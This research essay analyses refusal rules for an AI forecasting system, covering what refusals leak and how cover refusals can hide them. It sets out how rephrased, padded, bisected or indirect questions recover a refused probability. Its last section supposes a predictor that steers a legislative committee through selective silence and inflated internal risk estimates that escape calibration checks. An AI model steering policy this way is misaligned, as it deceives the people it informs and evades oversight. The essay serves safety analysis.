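
In Biskup's example, a system holding health records must keep secret that a patient called Lisa has both a low workload and high costs. The asker knows that a broken arm means a low workload and a broken leg means high costs. The system confirms that Lisa's arm is broken, which gives away only half of the secret. It then refuses to say whether her leg is broken. It would refuse even if her leg were fine, so the refusal doesn't reveal whether the leg is broken.

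Scientist AI's Guardrail could work similarly. It would calculate Δ, the rise in the log-odds of the named harm, for every self-consistent answer, not just the one the Scaffold has chosen. It would refuse if Δ reached the threshold α for any of them. For the licensing law with α at 0.1, the answer 0.2 fails this test, so the Guardrail would also withhold 0.8, and a refusal would no longer show that the answer was 0.2.

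In the recipe and timeline examples, the system needs to widen its check to every answer the asker thinks possible. It would then refuse all 100 recipes and withhold long AI timelines as well as short ones.

This has two drawbacks. The system gives up 99 harmless answers about recipes to protect one. And for the licensing law, the Guardrail still relies on the predictor's private estimate of how each forecast would affect the risk of an accident, so a refusal reveals that at least one of the answers was dangerous, though not which one.

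### Why an honest predictor cannot lie instead

*Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, by Biskup and Weibert, describes two ways of protecting secrets, refusing to answer and lying. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied refusal in 1983, and Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian studied lying in 1995. In Lisa's case, a lying system would say that her leg was not broken, and the asker would not notice that anything was being hidden.

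Lying has a logical difficulty too, because the lies have to stay consistent. If the asker already knows that a patient has either cancer or AIDS, the censor cannot say "no" to both. A censor that lies must therefore also hide the fact that the patient has one of the two, so it has more to protect than a censor that refuses. Biskup also describes a combined method that lies when the lie would be harmless and refuses when both the truth and the lie would reveal a secret.

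Whether refusal or lying works better depends partly on what the asker knows about the policy. Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, finds that when askers do not know what is secret, refusal can protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers. When askers do know, Biskup and Weibert note, the censor has to be more restrictive. An operator who publishes a refusal rule so that outsiders can audit it therefore has to accept this added restriction.

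Lying defeats the purpose of a predictor. People consult a system like Scientist AI for honest probabilities, and if it may lie about some questions, they have a reason to doubt every number it gives. Biskup and Weibert make the same point about hospitals, where doctors choosing a medication need to know that any answer the database gives them is true.

A false forecast can also influence what happens, as the effect of publishing 0.4 for the licensing law showed. A lie about a one-off event is harder to audit than a refusal, because an auditor can count refusals but can't tell the lie from any other forecast.

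### What each rule costs

The earlier calculation, in which a refusal raised the chance of high influence from 10% to 68%, assumed that the asker cannot tell one kind of refusal from another, but often the asker can. Suppose the predictor explains its 45 ordinary refusals, for instance by saying that the wording is ambiguous, and gives no reason for the other 95. Every unexplained refusal then concerns a high-influence question. If the predictor sends the same message in all 140 cases, the chance falls back to 68% and the predictor still answers as many questions, but 45 askers do not find out that they could have fixed their wording.

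Biskup and Weibert found that if a database replies "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer, a refusal reveals that it has one. Their censor therefore sometimes refuses when the true reply would be "I don't know". Four of its conditions for refusing protect a secret directly, and three more only disguise those refusals. Biskup and Weibert show that a secure censor needs at least three of these extra conditions. Scientist AI's "noprediction" symbol could disguise refusals in a similar way if the operator also used it for ambiguously worded questions and for questions where the Predictor's error is large.

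Random extra refusals go further. Suppose the predictor refuses, by chance, 225 of the 855 low-influence questions it would have answered, so that its rate of ordinary refusal rises from 5% to 30%. High-influence questions now make up about 96 of 366 refusals, or 26%. (The figure is 96 and not 95 because chance also catches about one of the five high-influence questions that the predictor had missed.)

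The table compares the rules on the same 1,000 questions, 100 of which have high influence. For the last row, all 1,000 belong to a single topic.

| Rule | Refusals | Safe answers lost | High-influence questions answered | Chance of high influence after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal per question, ordinary refusals explained | 140 | 45 | 5 | 100% if unexplained |
| Refusal per question, uniform message | 140 | 45 | 5 | 68% |
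| Uniform message and random extra refusals | 366 | 270 | 4 | 26% |
| Refusal of the whole topic | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 10% |

Of these rules, only refusing the whole topic leaves the asker's estimate at 10%, but it also means refusing the nine in ten questions that were safe to answer. Refusing safe questions at random lowers the estimate toward 10% only slowly. To bring it down to 20%, the predictor would have to refuse about 42% of the safe questions.

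Now suppose the predictor refuses a narrower topic, close votes in legislatures, which accounts for 100 of the 1,000 questions, and half of those 100 have high influence. If it answers everything else, it loses 50 safe answers, about as many as under refusal per question, and its refusals reveal nothing. But it also answers the 50 high-influence questions on other subjects, whereas refusal per question let through only five high-influence questions. I expect this to be the usual difficulty with public features, which take little effort to use and don't leak information but indicate influence only roughly.

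How many safe questions the predictor should refuse depends on what someone could do with the inference. The trade association's $500,000 campaign is worth $1.2 million if the outcome is movable, so it pays only when the chance of that exceeds about 42%. Raising the refusal rate on safe questions from 5% to 15% lowers the chance after a refusal to about 41%, which is just enough to deter the association, but leaves 90 more safe questions unanswered. Raising the rate to 30% would leave another 135 unanswered and would also deter only those with cheaper campaigns or more at stake. If the association already puts the chance at 50% for a close vote, the campaign pays before anyone has asked the predictor, and no number of extra refusals will deter it.

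### Why random refusals must not change on a second try

If the predictor makes a fresh random choice each time, an asker can undo the protection of random refusals by repeating the question. The predictor refuses a high-influence question every time, but a random refusal recurs only about one time in four. The chance of high influence is 26% after one refusal, 48% after two in a row and 61% after three. With further attempts it approaches 68%, the figure that the random refusals were meant to lower.

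The choice therefore has to be fixed for each question. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the Scaffold should make the choice. It could use a secret key to turn the text of a question into a random-looking number, and refuse if the number is below a set value. The same text would then always get the same decision. The key has to stay secret because an asker who had it could identify the random refusals and ignore them.

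A reworded question has different text, so the Scaffold would first have to detect that it means the same as the original. That is much harder than storing a key, and someone who rewords a question can learn more than the reason for a refusal.

This kind of cover resembles randomized response, a survey method in which chance determines some of the replies, so no single reply proves anything about the person who gave it. Better methods may exist. Richter (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, reports simulations of a scheme that improves substantially on randomized response, but it was designed for people reporting wrongdoing, not for forecasts.

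### Keeping account of what refusals reveal

Another approach is to let denials leak information but keep track of what they reveal. Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, propose an auditor that works out everything each denial reveals and uses it, along with past answers, to check the next query. They express this as a series of convex optimization problems, which computers can solve efficiently, and their method covers sums, maxima, minima and deviations. In the example with numbers between 0 and 100, such an auditor would record that the first two numbers are together at one end of the range. It could then detect that releasing a total of 50 for the second and third would reveal which end.

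A Scaffold could do something similar with probabilities, by calculating what an asker would believe after a refusal and adding only as many extra refusals as the case needs. Suppose the limit is 42%, the point at which the association's campaign becomes worthwhile. If 1% of questions on a topic have high influence, a refusal raises the asker's estimate that a given question is one of them to just 16%, so the predictor can refuse question by question without adding any. If 10% do, it needs the additional random refusals. If 50% do, the asker's estimate exceeds the limit before any refusal, and the best the predictor can do is refuse the whole topic, which leaves the estimate unchanged.

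The database version is more reliable because its auditor works from fixed numbers and a known list of past replies, while the Scaffold would have to rely on guesses about what askers believed beforehand. Askers can also pool their refusals or open several accounts, so a separate record for each account would understate what they know together.

The limit is hard to describe precisely because it concerns what people may come to know, not just which facts are secret. *Controlled Query Evaluation in DL-Lite through Epistemic Protection Policies (Extended Abstract)*, by Cima, Lembo and colleagues, presents a language for data protection policies that includes an operator for knowledge, which is closer to what a refusal rule would need. Whatever the notation, whoever runs the predictor should set the amount of cover for each topic in advance. If the Scaffold adjusted it to the predictor's estimate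 for each question, the rate of refusal would be another clue to that estimate.

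## How rephrased and indirect questions recover a refused answer

If a predictor refuses to give the probability that the licensing law will pass, someone can ask related questions that the refusal rule allows and calculate the number from the answers. This is possible because the laws of probability connect the answer to one question with the answers to many others.

### Routes to a refused probability

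Suppose the predictor privately gives the law a 0.4 chance if nobody publishes a forecast. The table shows replies consistent with this estimate and what the asker can do with them. The numbers are invented.

| Route | What the asker asks | Replies | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | Will the law fail to pass? | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Synonym or translation | The same question in other words or another language | 0.4 | None needed |
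| Splitting by cases | The law's chance if a key committee approves it, its chance if not, and the chance of approval | 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Downstream sign | Will the government open an AI licensing office by 2030? | 0.39 | (0.39 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.4 |
| Padding | Will the law pass and a fair ten-sided die show 1? | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Bounds | Is the probability below 0.5? Below 0.25? And so on | Yes, no, no, yes, yes | Between 0.375 and 0.406 |
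| Informed person | What chance would a leading analyst of the legislature give? | 0.45 | 0.4, if the analyst tends to be 0.05 too high |

Asking about the complement or using a synonym should not work against a well-made rule. Any reply that changes the law's chance of passing changes its chance of failing by the same amount, so the predictor's influence over each is 0.6. These two methods work when the software applying the rule reacts to a question's wording instead of its meaning. The other methods can work even if the software judges each question correctly in isolation.

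Splitting by cases uses the law of total probability. If L stands for the law passing and C for the committee's approval, then

P(L) = P(L | C) P(C) + P(L | not C) (1 − P(C))

Scientist AI's Predictor takes a context along with each statement, so an asker can put "the committee approved the bill" in the context. If all three replies are off by 0.05, the result is off by at most 0.08. The asker must supply the approval as a fact, not as an intervention. Approval is partly a sign of wider support for the bill, so the law's chance after a forced approval could differ from 0.7, and the total might not come to 0.4.

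A downstream sign is an event that usually follows the law and seldom happens without it. In the table, the licensing office opens with a probability of 0.9 if the law passes and 0.05 if it does not. The asker might take these figures from earlier licensing laws. The calculation divides by the difference between the two probabilities, so a smaller difference magnifies any error in the reply. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a reply that is off by 0.05 puts the estimate for the law off by 0.25.

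Padding gets a question past an influence limit. The die is independent of the law, so the predictor's replies can move the chance of the padded event only between 0.02 and 0.08. That is an influence of 0.06, so a rule that refuses only questions with an influence above 0.1 would allow the padded question. The asker gets a less precise answer, though. If the predictor rounds to two decimal places, a reply of 0.04 shows only that the law's chance is between about 0.35 and 0.45. Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor's query language to include the negation of every statement and the conjunction of any two, so it includes padded questions.

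### Five yes/no questions

Questions about bounds let the asker narrow down the probability by halving its possible range each time. If the probability is 0.4, the replies would be that it is below 0.5, not below 0.25, not below 0.375, below 0.4375 and below 0.40625. After these five replies, the asker knows the probability to within 1/32, or about 0.03. Five more would narrow the range to about 0.001.

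These questions are about the probability of the law, not the law itself. In Remark 4.17, Bengio and colleagues point out that a statement such as "the posterior probability of y given x is below b" has a determinate answer for a given set of training data, even when y is something nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions. The prior and the data determine whether the statement is true, so the predictor's reply cannot influence it. An influence trigger that considers only the statement in the question would therefore refuse to forecast the law but answer all five questions about the forecast.

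A harm trigger is harder to evade this way, because it depends on what happens after the release. If legislators read that the probability is below 0.5, they give up on the bill just as they would after a published 0.4, so a Guardrail with α at 0.1 blocks the reply. The Guardrail would probably allow the same reply to an asker who seemed likely to keep it private.

The Predictor only approximates the posterior, which also limits how precisely the asker can recover the refused answer. Its reply to a statement about a bound is therefore a probability, close to 0 or 1 when the bound is far from that answer and uncertain when it is near. Bengio and colleagues recommend a margin for approximation error in decisions that depend on a threshold. With an error of 0.02, the asker would learn little from the question about 0.40625, and the range would stay at about 0.06.

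Designers cannot simply remove such statements from the Predictor, because Bengio and colleagues use them to argue that it can support threshold decisions like the Guardrail's. The Scaffold itself asks the Predictor about the effect of publishing a particular number, and an asker who could also send these questions would learn more than the withheld probability. By asking about publishing 0.2 and 0.8, the asker would learn both self-consistent answers and that the influence is at least 0.6. The Scaffold can reserve these questions for internal use, but it then has to detect them however an asker words them.

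### Asking what an informed person would say

Bengio and colleagues call "the law will pass" a factual statement and "the analyst wrote that the law has a 45% chance" a communication act. When the Scaffold refuses the factual question, the asker can try asking about the communication act instead.

The reply is then a forecast of what the analyst would write, which the design is meant to keep separate from the Predictor's own estimate. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The Predictor can be certain that the society made the claim and still assign the claim itself a very low probability.

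A poorly informed person's forecast is therefore a poor guide to the withheld number, but the asker can ask about someone better informed. The more the imagined person knows, the closer their forecast should be to the Predictor's. Someone who had read all the available evidence and reported exact probabilities would say 0.4. The asker can also correct for a known bias, as in the table, or average the forecasts of several analysts whose errors differ.

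Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could in principle reproduce the next-word predictions of an ordinary language model, so an asker might obtain the analyst's whole memo, including the reasons. An influence trigger would again rarely block this request, since a forecast of the analyst's opinion usually has little effect on that opinion.

### Why the recovered number can mislead

The 0.4 in the table is the chance if nobody learns the prediction. The asker can rely on it only while it stays private and nobody acts on it in a way that affects the vote. Splitting by cases doesn't show that publishing 0.4 would lower the true chance to 0.2, because neither of the self-consistent answers, 0.2 and 0.8, appears in the calculation.

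Whoever assembles the number also gains an advantage over everyone else the predictor refused. Suppose somebody offers even odds on the law. An asker who knows that its chance is 0.4 can stake $1 against it and expect to gain $0.60 − $0.40 = $0.20. If the asker then leaks the number, the law's chance drops to 0.2 and the expected gain rises to $0.60. An opponent of the bill can benefit without betting, because leaking an honestly calculated 0.4 halves the law's chance.

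A public answer would at least reach both sides at the same time. When rephrased or indirect questions can get around a refusal, whoever has the skill and patience to piece together the number learns it and decides whether to share it.

### Why the set of refused questions keeps growing

To keep users from working out the law's chance, the predictor must refuse enough questions that no combination of permitted answers determines a refused one. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) sets the same standard for databases, where a policy should hold even when users reason from what they already knew and the answers to earlier queries.

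Blocking the committee route would sacrifice few answers on other subjects, because the rule could bar every question about the law's chance under some condition. Downstream signs are harder to block without losing useful answers. The asker may already know how often a licensing office opens after a licensing law passes, so the rule would have to bar the question of whether the office will open, which a landlord with space to let might have an ordinary reason to ask. The rule would then have to protect that answer too, by barring questions about its complement, cases and signs, such as whether the government will advertise for inspectors. Barring a whole topic doesn't solve the problem either, because many signs belong to other topics.

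The Scaffold could detect such questions automatically by asking the Predictor how likely each event is with and without the law, and refusing when the two probabilities are far apart. This would also catch synonyms and complements, where one probability is 1 and the other 0. A stricter limit would catch weaker signs but refuse more of the ordinary questions, and the asker can still combine the signs that are too weak to be refused. If one weak sign gives the law's probability to within 0.25, the average of 25 such signs with independent errors gives it to within about 0.05.

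Operators of statistical databases met this difficulty in the 1970s. Many databases refused queries that covered very few records, or nearly all of them. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed how to recover the refused statistics. In one example, a database of twelve university employees answers only queries that cover between 2 and 10 of them. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database will not give her salary. It does give the total salary of all women, $90,000, and of all women except computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

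A "general tracker" does the same for any refused query, and finding one requires no knowledge of anyone in the database. It is a group of middling size, such as the seven men among the twelve employees. The asker combines the forbidden group with the tracker, then with everyone outside the tracker, adds the two results and subtracts the total for the whole database. At most six queries are necessary. The corresponding formula for probabilities, with T as any other event, is

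P(L) = P(L or T) + P(L or not T) − 1

Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have a general tracker. They concluded that severely limiting the size of queries would make a database useless for statistics and still fail to secure the records.

How much an answer reveals also depends on what the asker already knows. Shmatikov gives three sums, x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. If the values can be any real numbers, the sums don't determine any of the four. If the asker knows that each value is either 0 or 1, they can work out that x and y are 0 and w and z are 1. Refusing a given set of questions may therefore hide an answer from one asker but not from a better-informed one.

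The protection also has to hold across sessions and across people who cooperate. Five people can each ask one of the five yes/no questions, and no single reply reveals much. Only the Scaffold could detect the pattern, by comparing each new question with all earlier questions from every user. If it cannot identify who is cooperating, the cautious course is to treat all users as one person. What each user is allowed to learn then depends on what strangers asked earlier. A simulatable rule, which bases refusals on public features of the question, doesn't help, because here the information leaks through the answers.

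### Limiting the number of questions

An operator can limit how many questions an asker may put, without having to identify every dangerous combination of questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses such a limit in a system where a language model inspects private data, such as computer code, for an outside examiner. The model can give only four replies: true, false, unsure or error. Without the limit, the examiner could still extract a secret key one binary digit at a time by asking whether the first digit is 1, then the second, and so on.

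With K questions and A possible replies to each, there are A^K possible sequences of replies, so

total leakage ≤ K × log₂(A) bits

Rowstron suggests a budget of 40 questions. With four possible replies to each, the answers can carry at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits, far too few to reveal a 256-bit key.

A probability takes far fewer bits to reveal. Five bits are enough to locate the licensing law's chance to within 0.03, so 80 bits would cover 16 refused probabilities at that precision. Numerical replies can also carry more information than a yes or no. Bengio and colleagues define a released reply as either "noprediction" or a probability between 0 and 1 with B binary digits. There are exactly 2^B possible replies, so each answer can carry up to B bits. With eight digits, permitting one wrong question could reveal the entire refused probability.

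The formula gives an upper limit, and most replies reveal much less about any particular refused answer. But the limit grows with the number of people who cooperate. A thousand askers with Rowstron's budget could together receive up to 80,000 bits, so budgets suit a closed service with a few identified users better than a public one.

An operator could instead set one budget for each sensitive subject and count every user's questions against it. Four yes/no questions about the law would leave a range of about 0.06. The Scaffold would still have to identify which questions relate to the law, including questions about office space and job advertisements.

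### Why accuracy makes rewording more effective

Indirect questions work best on a predictor whose answers are consistent with one another, as a good forecaster's should be. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models against ten logical conditions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. These include giving paraphrases equal probabilities, making the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1, and satisfying the case-splitting formula. An asker could recover a refused answer exactly from a forecaster that met these conditions perfectly.

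The models of 2024 fell well short of that. Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. They counted a violation when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its complement. OpenAI's o1-mini violated the paraphrase condition on more than half of the pairs and the case-splitting condition on just under half of the sets.

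More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. For paraphrases, inconsistency correlated with forecasting error at 0.57 on questions from prediction platforms but only 0.13 on questions from news articles.

More recent forecasters still contradict themselves when they receive related questions separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it for the probabilities of events and their complements. Each pair should sum to 1, but the sums were off by a root-mean-square average of about 0.22. They then trained a second model to reconcile the forecasts by reading the first model's reasoning on a whole group of related questions. The average gap fell to about 0.07, and the Brier score, a measure of squared forecasting error, improved by 9.3%. After this correction, someone who used the complement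 to recover a refused answer would therefore have come much closer to it.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most of the models it covers, but its checks compare possible outcomes of a single event. Probabilities may be easier to keep consistent when a model considers the outcomes together.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy chosen conditions, and it became more consistent on those conditions without reliably becoming more accurate. An operator might instead hope for a predictor that is accurate on each question but too inconsistent for anyone to combine its answers.

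Adding random errors to the answers would give little protection against rephrasing. If each wording received an independent error of about 0.1, the average over 25 wordings would be off by only about 0.02, while everyone who asked once would get a worse forecast. Averaging helps even without added errors. Yuan and colleagues improved the Brier score by 6.6% by averaging ten runs of each question.

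Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn what a statement means partly from its paraphrases and translations, and they suggest testing whether it gives the same answer to each version. A Predictor that passes this test deserves more trust, and its refused answers are easier to recover by rephrasing the question.

### How much refusals depend on wording

Studies of chat models show that harmless rewording can change whether a model refuses. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked an open-weight model to recommend local services, using nine different phrasings. The model never refused one phrasing that asked for a list, while it refused 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes when the question sounded like a request for personal advice. But the answers were often worthless. Only 4% of the doctors it named matched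 a clinician in the right city, and even those matches were coincidences of name. Someone who rewords a question to get past a predictor's refusal may likewise get a forecast that there was good reason to withhold.

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) studied the problem more broadly, using about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of paraphrases. Refusal rates ranged from 2% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62% for Llama 2 13B. Models sometimes accepted one wording and refused a close equivalent, and models that refused more often were not always less consistent. The test of similarity was fairly loose, so some of the paraphrases may differ in meaning.

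The effect of wording also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that refusals varied with the prompt when models judged whether text was offensive, but hardly at all when they judged whether one sentence followed from another.

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), models refused more often when told that a request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Rewording this introduction did not remove the effect. Llama refused 11 out of 200 times with the original lawyer introduction and 12 with the reworded one. For Apertus, rewording raised the number from 34 to 57.

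None of these studies tested forecasts. A chat model's refusals also come mostly from training, whereas Scientist AI's come from comparing a predicted harm with a threshold. The Scaffold's decisions would vary with wording only if the Predictor's risk estimates did, but near the threshold a small variation is enough to change a decision. For example, the answer 0.2 on the licensing law has a Δ of about 0.17. If α were 0.16 and the estimates varied by 0.02 between wordings, the Guardrail would block the answer to some wordings and release it for others.

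The asker needs only one wording to succeed. If each wording has an 80% chance of being refused and the decisions are independent, ten wordings produce at least one answer 89% of the time. Decisions on similar wordings probably aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. The Scaffold could reduce it further by generating its own rewordings of each question and refusing the question if the Guardrail blocks any of them, though it would then refuse more questions it could safely answer.

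## How selective silence on AI-risk questions could steer policy

So far the predictor has applied its refusal rule honestly. Suppose instead that it has a slight preference about AI policy and some control over which questions it refuses. It could then influence a decision through selective silence, choosing which questions to refuse based on what its answers would be, without publishing a false probability.

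### Ten questions and a threshold

A legislative committee asks the predictor ten questions, each about the chance of a different kind of serious AI accident within five years if the rules stay as they are. The committee will recommend new rules if the mean of the published answers is at least 0.24. Five of the true answers are 0.10 and five are 0.40, so the mean is 0.25 and the committee recommends new rules.

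The predictor slightly prefers that the rules stay as they are. If it withholds two of the 0.40 answers, the mean of the other eight is 1.7/8 = 0.2125, and the committee does nothing. Withholding one would have been enough, since 2.1/9 is about 0.233, but withholding the second puts the mean further below the committee's threshold for acting.

The usual checks on a forecaster would not detect selective silence. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 0.40 happen about 40% of the time, and withholding some of those forecasts doesn't change how often the other events happen. A scoring system that ignores refusals would even rate the steering predictor slightly above an honest one, because its average expected squared error is lower. That error is 0.09 for a correct forecast of 0.10 and 0.24 for a correct forecast of 0.40, and it averages 0.165 over all ten questions but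 0.146 over the eight published ones.

A predictor with the opposite preference would withhold two of the 0.10 answers. That raises the published mean to 0.2875, so a committee with a threshold of 0.28 would act even though the mean of all the answers is below the threshold.

A chat model that decides when to refuse directly controls its silences. In the Scientist AI design, the Scaffold decides, but it relies on the Predictor's estimates of what would follow each reply. Suppose the risk of the named harm is 1.1% after a refusal and 1.19% after releasing the answer. Then Δ is about 0.08, and a Guardrail with α set to 0.1 releases the answer. If the Predictor overstates the second figure as 1.22%, Δ rises to about 0.105 and the Guardrail withholds the answer. The system publishes no false number, because the overstated estimate stays internal. Later events can't expose the overstatement either,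 because nobody sees what would have happened after a release. This example doesn't show whether training would give the Predictor a preference that leads it to overstate the risk.

### Why assuming the worst should defeat silence

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave an argument in 1981 that implies selective silence should not work. If readers know that someone has an answer and could prove it, they should assume that silence hides the worst one. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) illustrates this with a student who says only that they came in the top ten. A rational reader would conclude that the student came tenth, because a student who came ninth would have gained by saying so.

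The argument is called unravelling because it proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the true answer to a risk question is equally likely to be 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 or 0.40, and readers know that the predictor wants them to believe the risk is low. If it never answered, readers would assume the average, 0.25, so it would do better to publish the answer whenever it was 0.10 or 0.20. Silence would then mean 0.30 or 0.40, an average of 0.35, so it would do better to publish 0.30 as well. Readers would then know that a refusal meant 0.40.

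A committee that reasons this way enters 0.40 for each of the two missing answers, gets a mean of 0.25 and acts, so the predictor gains nothing by refusing.

This is a serious objection, and the example meets two of its conditions, since the predictor never publishes a false probability and loses nothing by publishing a true one. The argument also assumes that readers know the predictor was free to answer and that they know which way it wants to move them. A refusal rule undermines the first assumption, and the second may also fail.

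### Refusals with an innocent explanation

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so they treat silence as only moderately bad. Managers with bad news therefore gain by staying silent.

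Scientist AI's Predictor always produces a probability, so readers cannot attribute a refusal to ignorance. But they could attribute it to a rule against releasing answers that would influence the outcome being predicted. Companies, insurers and legislators all respond to published AI-risk figures, so the committee would find it believable that an answer to any of its ten questions would have too much influence.

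To see how much cover this gives, return to the four equally likely answers and suppose that the rule refuses 20% of questions whatever the answer. Out of 100 questions, 20 are honest refusals with an average answer of 0.25. Of the remaining 80, 20 have the answer 0.40, and the predictor withholds those as well. A refusal then implies

(20 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.40) / 40 = 0.325

so the predictor has made a risk of 0.40 look like 0.325, even to readers who know that it steers whenever it can. It still publishes 0.30, which looks better than silence. Once honest refusals exceed a third of all questions, silence implies less than 0.30 and the predictor gains by hiding that answer too.

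A designer can add random refusals so that each refusal reveals less, but this also makes it easier for a predictor that is trying to steer policy to hide its strategic refusals among the honest ones.

The committee is in a different position from these readers, because it doesn't know whether the predictor steers at all. Suppose that it has no other clue to the missing answers, that an honest refusal implies 0.25 (the average for such questions), and that a deliberate one implies 0.40. If d is the probability it gives to deliberate withholding, each missing answer counts as 0.25 + 0.15d. The eight published answers sum to 1.7, so the committee acts if

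1.7 + 2(0.25 + 0.15d) ≥ 2.4

which requires d to be at least two-thirds. Suspicion alone isn't enough: a committee that thinks deliberate withholding as likely as not will leave the rules unchanged.

The refusals are some evidence of steering, so the committee could have started out less suspicious than that. If a predictor honestly following the rule refuses 20% of questions, it will refuse exactly two in ten about 30% of the time. Assume a steering predictor would always refuse exactly two. By Bayes' rule, reaching odds of 2 to 1 in favor of steering then requires initial odds of 2 × 0.30 = 0.60, or a probability of 38%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of refusals and for a rule that leads to refusing 5% of questions.

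| 0.40 answers withheld | Published mean | Suspicion needed to act | Initial suspicion needed (5% honest refusals) | Initial suspicion needed (20% honest refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 33% | 14% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.213 | 67% | 13% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.186 | 78% | 4% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.150 | 83% | 0.5% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.100 | 87% | 0.04% | 15% |

Under the 5% rule, almost anyone would detect a steering predictor that withheld four or five answers. Under the 20% rule, two or three refusals are hard to distinguish from bad luck, and few governments would consult a predictor that they already thought 38% likely to be manipulating them. The last two columns are minimums, because a committee unsure how many answers a steering predictor would withhold would need to start out even more suspicious.

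An honest rule can mislead the committee too. Forecasts of high risk probably influence people more than forecasts of low risk, so an influence trigger might refuse 30% of the 0.40 questions and 10% of the others. The published mean would then average about 0.23, and a committee that ignored the refusals would usually fail to act even though nobody had steered it. A committee that knew these rates would treat an honest refusal as 0.325 instead of 0.25. With two answers missing, a one-third probability of deliberate withholding would then be enough for it to act.

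It would also help to have an outside auditor who can establish whether the rule required a given refusal. Dye shows a similar effect for companies in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, where firms withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether the firm had information.

### How people read silence in experiments

The calculations assume a committee that reasons correctly. In laboratory versions of the problem, people are usually too trusting.

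In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had one participant, the sender, learn a piece of information and choose whether to disclose it to another, the receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were accurate. Receivers were not sceptical enough when information was withheld, so senders gained by withholding it. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann reviewed several such experiments and found that the participants with the worst information were generally not the only ones who concealed it.

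*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence, from an experiment with 414 students in New York. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The sender saw the colour and some balls drawn from the urn, each marked A, B, C or D. Balls marked A were much more common in the red urn (45% against 10%), and balls marked D in the yellow one. The sender could show the receiver some of the balls but could not fake any. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher that estimate was.

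In two versions of the game, the sender could show every ball, one in the first version and three in the second. Senders showed 66% of the balls in the first version and 63% in the second, while theory predicted at least 78% and 73%. Receivers who saw no balls gave probabilities that were too high by about 10 percentage points in the first version and 15 in the second. Receivers who saw all the balls were off by 5 points or less.

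These errors are large enough to matter to the committee. Suppose it were certain that the predictor had withheld both answers deliberately, so that the correct value for each was 0.40. If the committee erred in the predictor's favour by 10 to 15 points, it would enter 0.25 to 0.30, get a mean of 0.22 or 0.23, and leave the rules unchanged. Students guessing about urns are an imperfect guide to legislators with expert staff, but any error of more than 5 points in that direction would have the same result.

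In the other versions, the sender picked which one or three balls to show out of 10 or 50. Senders rarely held anything back and showed their best balls, and receivers' errors were about as large as when balls were missing. Receivers did become more sceptical as the pool grew. When they saw a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average if it was the only ball drawn and at 0.64 if the sender had chosen it from 50. But when Farina and colleagues compared equally favourable displays, they found that receivers had made only about two-thirds of the adjustment they should have.

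People who learn of the committee's findings second-hand may not know that it declined some questions. A newspaper might, for example, print the eight published risks without mentioning the refusals. Farina and colleagues cite evidence that mutual fund companies make a similar selection when they advertise their better-performing funds.

In Jin and colleagues' game, the sender had one fact to disclose or withhold. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that in many settings the sender has verifiable information about several things. The committee faces such a sender, and eight accurate answers might make it less inclined to assume the worst about the two missing ones.

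Readers' hopes about the answer can also affect how sceptically they interpret silence. Hagenbach and Saucet had participants in Berlin guess a rank from 1 to 5 after another participant sent a truthful but possibly vague message about it. The rank was meaningless for some readers and was their own standing on an intelligence test for others. Over 2,000 rounds with 200 readers, people drew the sceptical conclusion less often when it implied that they had done badly, and no more often than usual when it implied that they had done well. Ministers who have told voters that AI is safe have a similar reason to read a refusal generously. But readers who scored higher on the test were better at sceptical inference, which is some reason to expect expert staff to do better.

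Practice also helps. Farina and colleagues showed participants the urn's colour and all the balls after every round, and in many versions of the game receivers grew more sceptical over 30 rounds. A committee gets almost no such practice, because it may wait five years to learn whether an accident happens, and it never learns what the predictor withheld unless someone opens the sealed answers.

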